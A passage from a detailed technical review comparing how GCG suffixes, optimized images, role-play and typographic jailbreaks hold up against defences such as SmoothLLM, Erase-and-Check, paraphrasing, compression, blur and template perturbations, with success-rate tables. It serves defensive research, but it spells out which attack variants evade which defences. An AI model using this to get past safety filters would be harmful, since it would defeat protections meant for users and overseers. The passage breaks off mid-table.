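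A faster variant provides some indirect evidence. It checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions, or six out of 20. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their small filter with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, this variant caught more than 90% of the attacks. If a 20-token suffix stopped working only once all of it was gone, six random checks would include the version without the suffix 30% of the time. To miss fewer than 10% of attacks, at least six of the 20 shortened versions must expose the request, assuming the number is the same for every suffix. The suffixes must therefore have failed while some of their tokens were still there.

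Another variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score. After nine deletions, the filter caught over 94% of attacks. But nine tokens out of 20 is a lot to remove, and these suffixes were built to fool a classifier, not a chat model.

Erase-and-Check has a serious drawback, because every extra version it checks is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt 5% of the time, independently, then 21 checks would reject the prompt 66% of the time. Kumar and colleagues found far fewer errors, with about 97% of safe prompts passing, but ChatGPT had written those prompts for the experiment. *AISafetyLab* (2025) tested the defence on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The defended model refused 99.6% of them, compared with 5.2% for the undefended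 model.

### Retests from 2025 and 2026

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of the tests and added a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give GCG's success rate, and the last gives accuracy on ordinary instructions.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions followed, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
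| None | 95.2% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 31.3% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 0% | 10.3% | 34.4% |
| Semantic smoothing, random rewrites | 7.4% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 42.5% |
| Semantic smoothing, chosen rewrites | 2.2% | 0% | 2.4% | 56.2% |

The older models behave as before. On Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM eliminated only 38% of the successes, compared with 91% on Vicuna. Suffixes for Qwen2.5 may be less brittle. Or perhaps many of the 19.4% were requests that Qwen2.5 would have answered without a suffix, or harmless replies that the judge miscounted, so there was no working suffix for typos to disrupt. Results for requests without a suffix would settle this, but the table doesn't include them.

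The fact that 10.3% of attacks got past Erase-and-Check suggests that something other than the suffix was involved. The guarantee above allows this only if the filter misses at least that share of the plain requests, or if some suffixes were longer than the deletion limit.

Paraphrasing also looks weaker in one retest. *AISafetyLab* tested GCG on a later version of Vicuna-7B with 50 requests and reports that paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 34%, whereas Jain and colleagues had found a rate of 5% after paraphrasing. The two tests used different requests and judges. The paraphraser may also matter, because one that turns suffixes into readable instructions preserves more of the attack than one that drops them.

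Shen, Zhao and colleagues tested paraphrasing and semantic smoothing on a much wider range of models, using Llama-3.1-8B for all the rewriting, and ranked both among the strongest defences. Their averages cover all kinds of jailbreak, so they don't measure the effect on suffix attacks alone. Attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 succeeded less than 3% of the time with no defence, so paraphrasing had very few successful attacks to prevent on those models.

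## Cropping, resizing, compression and noise on optimized images

A paraphraser can delete an adversarial suffix entirely, which makes the resulting failures hard to interpret. Image edits mostly avoid this problem, because light compression or a narrow crop changes the pixels only a little and leaves the picture recognizable. Phones and websites also routinely shrink and compress pictures, so a fragile optimized image might fail before any defender tries to stop it.

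### The destruction rate

The first measurements come from image classifiers, several years before anyone jailbroke a vision-language model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, slightly altered pictures so that a classifier named the wrong object. They printed the pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone and ran the classifier on the photographs. To measure how many attacks this undid, they defined the destruction rate of a transformation T as

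d = N(right when clean, wrong when attacked, right again after T) / N(right when clean, wrong when attacked),

where N counts images. Pictures that the classifier got wrong anyway drop out of both counts, so the measure has a clean-image control built in. The equivalent for a jailbreak would count only requests that the model refuses with an ordinary image and answers with the optimized one.

Attacks made in many small steps were more fragile than those made in one large step. When each colour value could change by at most 16 levels, photographing the printout undid 12.5% of one-step attacks and 40.4% of many-step attacks. It undid 72.2% of attacks that used small steps to reach the label the classifier considered least likely. Among attacks that had fooled the classifier with high confidence, the rates for the two many-step methods were higher, at 60.0% and 87.5%. Kurakin and colleagues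 suggest that these attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values that a camera doesn't preserve.

None of the simpler edits made on a computer destroyed every attack, but blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the many-step attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of attacks for two of the three methods and less than 20% for the most fragile one.

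The many-step attacks in that experiment took about 20 steps, while searches for jailbreak images often take hundreds or thousands. If finer optimization makes an image more fragile, jailbreak images should break very easily. In the FORCE study, Lin and colleagues saw a similar trend within a single search on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Between steps 150 and 250, the attack depended mainly on the image's coarse features. By step 750, removing one band of fine detail broke it.

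*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared several image edits as defences for a classifier. The best simple edit took 30 small random crops of each attacked picture, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's predictions. The classifier then labelled 40–60% of attacked pictures correctly, while its best possible accuracy on clean pictures was 76%. Rebuilding each attacked picture from a random sample of its pixels, or from patches of clean photographs, gave 30–40%.

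Cropping had an advantage in that comparison because the classifier had been trained on randomly cropped pictures. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained it on pictures edited in each of the other ways, which made all the defences much stronger against the existing attacks. But JPEG compression gave little protection against new attacks made against the retrained classifiers. An edit that defeats existing attack images may therefore do much less against images made to attack a model trained on that edit.

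### Fourteen edits on Qwen-VL

*Seeing No Evil*, by Li, Ren and Zhu, has the most detailed test on jailbreak images. They applied 14 edits to images optimized against Qwen-VL and measured attack success on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They report results for a standard search, which only tries to make harmful answers more likely, and for their own method, which also draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions and towards the image.

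| Edit | Standard search | Attention-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 66% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Blur, 3×3 pixels | 8% | 9% |
| Blur, 5×5 pixels | 2% | 3% |
| Shrink to 90%, then enlarge | 7% | 10% |
| Crop to 90%, then enlarge | 9% | 7% |
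| Crop to 70%, then enlarge | 7% | 9% |
| Brightness and contrast +10% | 6% | 85% |
| Brightness and contrast +20% | 5% | 25% |
| Brightness and contrast −10% | 6% | 16% |
| Brightness and contrast −20% | 4% | 14% |

JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible, but it stopped at least 86 of the attention-guided method's 92 successes and at least 56 of the standard method's 61. Slight resizing, mild blur and a 90% crop were about as effective. Harsher compression and tighter crops were no more effective than the mildest settings.

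Noise of 0.02 did not measurably reduce either image's success. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that noise moves a typical value by about 5 of the 255 steps. Weak noise probably does less harm than resizing or cropping because it leaves the optimized pattern in place, while resizing and cropping shift the pattern and blend neighbouring pixels. But at 0.05, or about 13 steps, the standard image's success fell to 5% and the attention-guided image's to 19%.

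The two methods differ most under changes in brightness and contrast. A 10% increase hardly affected the attention-guided image but almost completely stopped the standard one from working. A 10% decrease cut the attention-guided image's success rate to 16%, and it isn't clear why darkening did so much more damage than brightening. The standard image's failure is also surprising, because Kurakin and colleagues found that changes in brightness and contrast were the least destructive edits. The attention-guided method's much higher starting success rate did not protect it against compression, blur, resizing or cropping.

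The table rests on less data than its size suggests. Li, Ren and Zhu report a margin for each rate, such as 61.0 ± 4.9, and describe it as a standard deviation. These margins match the sampling error for 100 requests, √(p(1 − p)/100), so they don't appear to measure variation between repeated runs. They also can't reflect variation between images. Both methods aim to produce a single image that works with any request, so each column probably describes one image.

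Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. For example, its main text gives a 52.0% success rate for transferred images on GPT-4o, while its appendix gives an average of 17.0%. A drop from 92% to 6% is far too large to be sampling error, but the experiment is worth repeating with more images. A repeat should also ask ordinary questions about ordinary pictures with the same edits, although most would probably still be easy to answer after a 10% crop or light JPEG compression.

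### Comparing with an ordinary image

The Qwen-VL test has no clean-image control, so the remaining 5–10% could come from a weakened attack or simply be the model's normal rate.

In the same paper, Li, Ren and Zhu also tried ready-made images from an earlier attack, BAP, on Qwen-VL. These barely worked, with a success rate of 4.2% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. An optimized image that doesn't work should give roughly the same rate as no attack, so 5% on JailbreakBench may well be the floor. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of requests differ.

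Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, tested a different model and edit, with a proper control. They paired the optimized images that Qi and colleagues had made for MiniGPT-4 with 1,200 text openings chosen because they tend to draw toxic continuations. An attack counted as successful if an automatic classifier rated the model's text as toxic, which is a looser test than getting a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

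The edit was DiffPure, which adds a little noise to an image and then partly removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The table shows the share of answers that were toxic. The limit on pixel changes is given in steps out of 255.

| Image | Before DiffPure | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8% | not reported |
| Ordinary with random noise | 44.1% | 44.3% |
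| Optimized, limit 16 | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Optimized, limit 32 | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| Optimized, limit 64 | 67.2% | 44.5% |

After DiffPure, all three optimized images ended up near 45%, regardless of their original strength. Random noise on an ordinary image gave almost the same rate. DiffPure therefore seems to have removed the optimized pattern completely and left something that acts like plain noise.

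How much of its effect the weakest attack appears to keep depends on the control. The attack began 18.8 points above the ordinary image's 34.8%, and at 45.0% it is still 10.2 points above, so by this comparison it appears to keep more than half of its effect. Compared with the noisy image, it keeps almost nothing. As with typos in text, the fairest comparison is an ordinary input that has gone through the same edit.

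Noise can make a model less safe even with no attack present. On ordinary images, noise of 0.1 raised the share of toxic answers from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2-8B and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B. It also lowered InternVL2's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, from 59.9% to 54.4%. The drop in safety is one possible reason the standard image on Qwen-VL did slightly better with mild noise than without it, although the difference of five or six points could easily be chance.

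Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on safety examples and ordinary instructions, adding noise to most of the training images. With these models, DiffPure brought the toxic rate back to about the level of an ordinary, unedited image. On the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an optimized image with a limit of 32 raised the rate from 16.0% to 53.7%, and DiffPure reduced it to 13.6%. The corresponding figures were 43.6%, 62.5% and 43.9% for LLaVA, and 29.9%, 70.6% and 33.4% for InternVL2. This is better evidence of brittleness than the Qwen-VL table because the toxic rates are known for an ordinary image and for the optimized image before and after DiffPure. But DiffPure rebuilds the whole image, which is a more elaborate change than cropping or JPEG compression.

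### Noise on images from another model

Added noise did not appear to weaken the optimized images in the FORCE study. Lin and colleagues optimized images on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, used them against a different model, Idefics3-8B, and added uniform or Gaussian noise. The attack succeeded on 64% of 100 harmful requests without noise and on 62–68% with it. The strongest noise was 32 steps, as large as the limit on the optimized changes.

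This result covers only noise, so it doesn't contradict the failures under cropping, resizing and compression on Qwen-VL. It does differ from the result for stronger noise, where about 13 steps was enough to stop most attacks.

Lin and colleagues' way of counting successes could hide a decline. The attacker could try up to 100 different images per request, and a single harmful answer counted as a success. For example, if each image's chance of success fell from 5% to 2.5%, the success rate over 100 images would fall only from 99.4% to 92%. With only one image allowed per request, the success rate without noise was 42%, but they did not test that version with noise.

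The number of attempts suggests that noise caused no such hidden decline. Without noise, the attack used an average of 40.0 images per request, counting each failed request as 100. The 36% of requests that failed account for 36 of those 40 images, so successful requests needed about six images each, which is about as many as they needed under the strongest noise.

A more serious problem is that Idefics3 might have answered many of these requests with any picture. The study doesn't report a success rate for an ordinary image on this model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimized images almost never work on models they weren't optimized against, so a 64% success rate on a different model looks suspiciously high. If Idefics3 would have answered half of the requests anyway, the attack had a much smaller effect for noise to disrupt.

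Another possible explanation is that the images really were robust to noise. FORCE checks slightly noisy copies of the image during its search, which should favour images that tolerate noise. If so, the result would show that a search can produce noise-tolerant images, but it would be weak evidence about images from a standard search.

### Compression and wrong descriptions

Optimized images can have effects other than jailbreaking a model, and some of these effects survive compression well. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues made a single pattern of small pixel changes for each type of vision encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into numbers the language model can use. Adding the pattern to almost any picture makes the model describe it wrongly. They tested this on 5,000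 pictures by asking the model for the main object in each, and counted a success if the answer differed enough in meaning from the original answer.

The first column of rates below gives the floor, which comes from asking twice about the same clean picture.

| Model | Clean picture, asked twice | With the pattern | With the pattern, JPEG quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9.4% | 96.1% | 49.3% |
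| LLaVA | 22.1% | 97.5% | 63.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.5% | 94.1% | 71.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 42.5% | 89.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.4% | 96.4% | 88.5% |

Compared with the control, which used clean pictures, compression removed 54% of the effect on LLaVA-1.5 but only 10% on Qwen2.5-VL. Results for one-sentence captions were similar. Success fell from 95.3% to 49.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 98.7% to 94.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. The control pictures were uncompressed, so a small part of the remaining effect could come from compression itself.

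The same JPEG setting nearly eliminated the jailbreaks on the older Qwen-VL. The results may differ partly because Kim and colleagues counted any sufficiently different answer as a success, whereas a jailbreak succeeds only if the model understands the request and gives a harmful answer. A damaged pattern could still confuse a model without being precise enough to make it comply. Kim and colleagues' pattern also had to work on a training set of 200,000 pictures, which may have made it less dependent on exact pixel values.

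Attacks that aim for a particular wrong description can also survive edits to the image, including on commercial models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested one such attack on GPT-4o and GPT-5, using 50 images and eight defensive edits. At JPEG qualities of 70, 80 and 90, the attack succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time on both models. Resizing had little effect. Apart from defences based on averaging, Gaussian noise and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the success rate most. On Qwen-VL, by contrast, mild noise was less effective as a defence than compression or resizing.

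A larger comparison used 100 image pairs on each of six commercial models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports mean success rates of 56%, 64% and 80% for three attack methods after JPEG compression at quality 75. Averaged over six defences, the rates were 43%, 50% and 69%, so compression was a relatively weak defence against all three. DISCO, a neural network that tries to repair the image, reduced the rates to 30%, 38% and 59%.

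Cropping doesn't always stop these attacks either. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested cropping images to 90% and then enlarging them, the same edit after which jailbreaks on Qwen-VL succeeded 7% and 9% of the time. On a Claude model, the paper's method beat an earlier one by 16.0 percentage points after this edit, so at least 16% of its attacks must still have worked. The method uses more broad, smooth pixel changes than fine ones.

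Unlike the Qwen-VL images, these newer attacks were designed to work on models whose weights the attacker couldn't read, so the images already have to tolerate differences between models. A jailbreak image built the same way might also survive compression and cropping, but the attacks' success at changing descriptions doesn't establish that.

Optimized images jailbreak commercial models too rarely for a comparable test. With up to 100 images per request, FORCE succeeded on 2% of requests on GPT-5, 2% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models. At a 2% success rate, even if a small change to the image stopped the attack completely, the drop would be hard to distinguish from chance.

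## Role-play and typographic jailbreaks under the same changes

Typos stop most GCG suffixes, and a little blur or compression stopped most of the optimized images on Qwen-VL. Brittleness distinguishes optimized jailbreaks only if semantic jailbreaks survive the same changes, which they usually do. A role-play prompt with a few typos still describes the same scene, and slightly noisy lettering is still legible. But the changes sometimes make semantic jailbreaks less effective, and in a few tests the attack succeeded more often after the change.

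### PAIR prompts under SmoothLLM

The closest comparison comes from Robey and colleagues, who ran SmoothLLM, their vote over copies with typos, against both GCG suffixes and PAIR prompts. They used ten copies and 5% edits throughout:

| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
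| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

On Vicuna, PAIR kept more than half of its success rate and GCG kept almost none. The gap was narrower on GPT-3.5, where PAIR kept about a sixth. GCG hardly worked on the other two models even before the changes, so we can't use those models to compare the two attacks.

Robey and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. That figure comes from the best of 30 combinations of edit rate and number of copies. With the fixed settings in the table, the factor is about six.

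Another defence in the same experiment may help explain why GPT-3.5 differs. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, instead of editing it. The filter cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 15% on GPT-3.5, but only from 82% to 81% on Vicuna and from 50% to 43% on GPT-4. The prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 must therefore have been unusual text. Deleting every word not found in a dictionary left PAIR's success rate unchanged on all four models, so the prompts weren't gibberish. Perhaps they combined ordinary words in odd ways and depended on exact wording more than most PAIR prompts do.

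Some of the drop in PAIR's success rate may come from the majority vote rather than the typos. PAIR stops searching once a prompt has worked, so some of its prompts will have worked by luck. If the model picks its words partly at random, a prompt that works 40% of the time would succeed on a majority of ten unedited copies only 17% of the time, compared with 97% for a prompt that works 80% of the time. A vote over unedited copies would show how much of the drop comes from voting alone, but Robey and colleagues don't report one. GCG's suffixes were subject to the same vote, so the difference between the two attacks on Vicuna is still good evidence that readable prompts survive typos better.

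### Handwritten prompts on newer models

PAIR prompts are readable, but they come from an automated search. *Breaking the Assumptions*, by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tests the kind of jailbreak that people share online. They collected 100 prompts, some from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and some they wrote themselves. Most of the techniques are familiar, such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and three people checked a sample of its classifications.

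With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. Edits can't lower a success rate of zero, so the evidence on whether jailbreaks survive edits comes from the other two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. The last column of the table below gives the highest rate among the four models that refused every prompt.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
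|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Masking 30% of tokens and refilling them | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 5% |

With character swaps, the average success rate of these prompts across all six models rose slightly, from 13.3% to 15.2%. JailbreakBench found that GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 80% to 4% with the same edit rate and number of copies.

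It's less clear that the swaps helped. Most of the rise comes from Phi-4, where success went up by 14 percentage points. Pratap and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But this is one of 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model, and they didn't correct for running so many.

The results for the two filters in the table happen to show how much success rates can vary between runs. A filter can only block prompts, so it can't by itself raise a jailbreak's success rate. Yet DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from zero to 11% under Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4's rose from zero to 5% under the perplexity filter. Something else must have changed between runs, such as the random choice of words, the settings or the judge's verdicts. If that can shift a rate by 11 points, a 14-point rise on one model is weak evidence that typos help jailbreaks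 succeed.

Masking had the largest effect. This defence hides 30% of the tokens at random, asks the same model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and takes a vote over seven refilled copies. It halved the success rate on Granite, a drop far too large to be chance, but the rate went up on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues point out that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt largely determines the rest, so a model that fills the gaps well will rebuild the jailbreak. They suggest that on Granite the masking sometimes removed enough of the story to prevent this. Hiding 30% of the tokens is a much bigger change than a few typos, so the Granite result doesn't show that these prompts are brittle in the way that GCG suffixes are.

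Rewriting the prompt didn't protect either model. Semantic smoothing had stopped most GCG attacks on Vicuna, but here the attack success rate rose by 8 points on Phi-4 and 6.5 on Granite. Those rises are also too small to mean much, but there is no sign of the sharp drop seen with GCG. This is to be expected, since a faithful paraphrase preserves the role-play story.

Pratap and colleagues ran Erase-and-Check with deletions of up to 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens. The average attack success rate was 13.16% at all three limits. Erase-and-Check shortens the prompt only for its safety filter, and the chat model still receives the full text, so the constant rate shows that longer deletions didn't help the filter. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't depend on any single part of the prompt, but this result doesn't show whether half of a role-play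 prompt would still get a harmful answer.

The paper's test of Erase-and-Check also has a problem. The paper reports 91 successful jailbreaks among prompts for which every shortened version was unsafe, but Erase-and-Check should have rejected all of these. Either "unsafe" refers to something other than the filter's verdict, or the test departed from the original method.

The audit would be stronger if it had tested optimized suffixes on the same six models. The contrast with GCG depends instead on experiments with Vicuna and Llama 2. Testing suffixes on the newer models would probably require a stronger search method than GCG, such as SALSA.

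### Prompts that survive edits can still be easy to catch

A jailbreak that tolerates typos may still fail because a model or a filter recognizes it. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on up to nine models, using 160 forbidden questions and eight defences. Erase-and-Check was the only defence that altered the input. Most of the others were classifiers, and the rest were a perplexity filter and a reminder to the model to behave responsibly. The table gives average success rates for five of the attacks. AIM is a popular handwritten role-play prompt, and Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta for detecting jailbreaks.

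| Attack | No defence | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 62% | 3% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| RandomSearch | 87% | 6% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 33% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 35% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| GCG | 57% | 46% | 9% | 12% | 2% |

Erase-and-Check was designed to remove adversarial suffixes, yet in the table it barely affected GCG, a suffix attack, and nearly eliminated the success of AIM, a role-play prompt. Deletion probably has little to do with the AIM result, because the filter also checks the complete prompt, and text that openly tells a model to ignore its rules is easy to flag.

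The GCG result has more to do with the questions. Erase-and-Check can catch a suffix attack only if its filter recognizes the plain question as harmful, and many of these questions are mild. Across the models, questions about political activities got an answer 86% of the time without a jailbreak. On the five open models that Chu and colleagues attacked with GCG, plain questions succeeded about 40% of the time on average, so the suffixes added only about 17 percentage points.

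Chu and colleagues attribute the other results to how much the prompts vary. AIM is a fixed template, and RandomSearch (which they call LAA) also starts from one, so a classifier can learn to detect them. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each request, and still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time with all eight defences running.

Newer models seem to recognize the templates even without an added defense. On Llama 3.1, AIM and two other popular handwritten prompts never succeeded, whereas the plain questions succeeded 39% of the time, so adding a template made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. A filter can also stop an attack that survives small changes to the input. RandomSearch mostly survived SmoothLLM's typos on Vicuna in JailbreakBench, but Prompt-Guard reduced its average success rate here to zero.

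### Refusals are brittle too

An edit can help an attack because a model's refusal also depends on small details of the input. Wolf and colleagues found that small edits helped plain harmful requests succeed, and *Do Anything Now* reports the same for handwritten jailbreaks.

The most extreme example needs only one character. Chat software wraps each user message in a fixed template, which typically ends with a label marking the start of the model's reply. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, added a single space after that label and sent 100 plain harmful requests to a range of models:

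| Model | Normal template | One added space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to how models split text into tokens. A tokenizer usually joins a space to the word that follows it, so a space is rarely its own token. When they ran 10,000 web texts through Llama 2's tokenizer, which Vicuna also uses, 96% of the tokens after a lone space were numbers. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to follow a lone space with a number. The reply then begins "1.", as a list of instructions would, and the model continues the list instead of refusing.

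The replies mostly fit this explanation. None of the models began its answer with a number under the normal template, but with the extra space Guanaco did so 98% of the time, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%. Llama-7B is an exception. Its replies began with whitespace in both cases, yet its success rate rose from 1% to 92%. A change in the first token can't fully explain that rise, though a change slightly later in the reply might.

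Some commercial models had a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues used interfaces that let a developer write the start of the model's reply. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding a space had no effect, but adding "1" raised the attack success rate from zero to 28%, and adding "Sure" raised it to 68%. On GPT-3.5, adding "1" raised the rate from 19% to 58%.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Lin and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, which was correct for 74 of the 80 replies they checked by hand. They also noticed that characters other than a space were more likely to produce gibberish, which this method counts as harmful. But errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 3% to 100%.

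This experiment shows how easily a refusal can fail without any persuasive text. GCG relies on the same weakness when it searches for a suffix that makes the reply open with "Sure, here is". The experiment doesn't measure SmoothLLM's effect on a model, because SmoothLLM puts typos in the user's message, not at the end of the template.

This may explain why the same typos can have opposite effects on different attacks. When a typo damages a GCG suffix, the attack loses most of its effect, and a slightly weaker refusal doesn't make up for that. A role-play prompt loses almost nothing, so the weaker refusal can make the attack more likely to succeed. Pratap and colleagues propose much the same explanation for Phi-4. They predict that heavier edits would raise success further on models that were already close to complying, but they did not test this. A control that applies the same typos to plain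 harmful requests is also missing.

### Noise, blur and rotation on drawn text

Typographic jailbreaks also require the model to be able to read the image. In a small test in the original FigStep study, Gong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 100, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, to images for 50 harmful requests. The success rate fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM, and it stayed at 92% on LLaVA. By comparison, noise of only about 13 steps was enough to stop most optimized images on Qwen-VL.

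Counting a request as a success if any of its five tries produced a harmful answer probably didn't hide a large decline. If every try had the same chance of succeeding, the success rate per try would have fallen from 37% to 33% for MiniGPT-4 and from 29% to 25% for CogVLM.

The noise stopped very few attacks, and it harmed ordinary use about as much as it harmed the attacks. On 30 harmless questions about pictures, correct answers fell from 15 to 13 for MiniGPT-4, from 26 to 25 for CogVLM and from 24 to 22 for LLaVA.

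Gong and colleagues suggest that the images still worked despite the noise because the letters were large and stood out from the background. The letters were bold, with a font size of 80 on an image 760 pixels wide. Changing how the text looked lowered the success rate much more than noise did. On MiniGPT-4, an automatic judge scored the standard image as successful 72% of the time, compared with 46% and 22% for two other renderings of the text. On LLaVA, the same changes lowered the rate only from 72% to 68% and 64%. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to how well each one reads images.

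The attack can work even when people can't read the text. Gong and colleagues tested a variant with black letters on a background that differed from black by only 16 steps of blue, and it still succeeded 68% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 64% on LLaVA and 52% on CogVLM. This semantic jailbreak depends on a tiny difference in colour, so it might fail under noise or compression just as an optimized image does. The noise test used the ordinary black-on-white version, so it doesn't show whether this variant would fail.

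In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models. They drew each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts in black letters 20 pixels high on a white 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image, and asked the model to follow the instructions in the image. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted any that contained something useful to an attacker as a success.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
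|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Half contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast together | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
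| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Noise, low contrast, inverted colours and moderate blur made little difference. The same unchanged 20-pixel images succeeded on Qwen3-VL 43.4% of the time here and 48.2% in another part of the study, so differences of up to about five points could easily be chance. By contrast, a mild blur had made most of the successful optimized images fail on the older Qwen-VL. The models and images differ, so running both kinds of attack on one model would be a fairer test.

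Heavy blur and rotation reduced jailbreak success. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude as relatively stable under rotation, but the jailbreak success rate against Claude fell by about half. The rate against GPT-4o was so low from the start that its stability means very little.

Small lettering had a similar effect to heavy blur. With letters 6 pixels high, success fell to 0.3% on GPT-4o, 1.2% on Claude and 15.0% on Mistral. By 10 pixels, success was close to its normal level on all four models, and it changed little above that. On Qwen3-VL, tiny letters and heavy blur both left a success rate of around 25%. The model may still have read some of the prompts, or the lenient judge may have counted vague answers as successes when the model couldn't read the text. Sending a blank image with the same typed instruction would help distinguish between these explanations.

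To test whether legibility explains these results, Balakrishnan and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns both texts and images into lists of numbers (vectors) so that similar content ends up close together. For a prompt with text vector t and image vector v, they measured the distance

d = ‖ v/‖v‖ − t/‖t‖ ‖.

A smaller distance suggests that the image still conveys the text. Across the conditions, attack success tended to be lower when the distance was larger, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.89 depending on the target model. That fits the legibility explanation, but the distance is an indirect measure of what the target model can read. Asking each model to copy out the text in the altered images would be more direct.

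Rotation complicates the claim that semantic jailbreaks survive, because turning an image by 30° would disrupt some typographic jailbreaks but leave a photograph easy to recognize. As a defense, it would suit a model that mostly receives photographs much better than one that has to read documents. An attacker could probably get around heavy blur by using larger letters, since a blur that makes 20-pixel letters unreadable should affect 80-pixel letters less.

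One threshold may not apply to every model. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models identify features of lettering, such as the font, in ordinary images, and the effects of image changes varied by model. Blur lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score of 66.7% by 17.3 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% under every change. Mild JPEG compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. Identifying a font requires finer detail than reading a word, so jailbreaks with large lettering should be less sensitive to these changes than the scores were.

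### Drawing the prompt is also a change

Some of the prompts Balakrishnan and colleagues used came from GCG and TAP, so their results also show what happens when someone renders an optimized text attack as an image. The model then receives the same words, but no longer as text tokens.

| Prompts | GPT-4o, typed | GPT-4o, drawn | Claude, typed | Claude, drawn | Qwen3-VL, typed | Qwen3-VL, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
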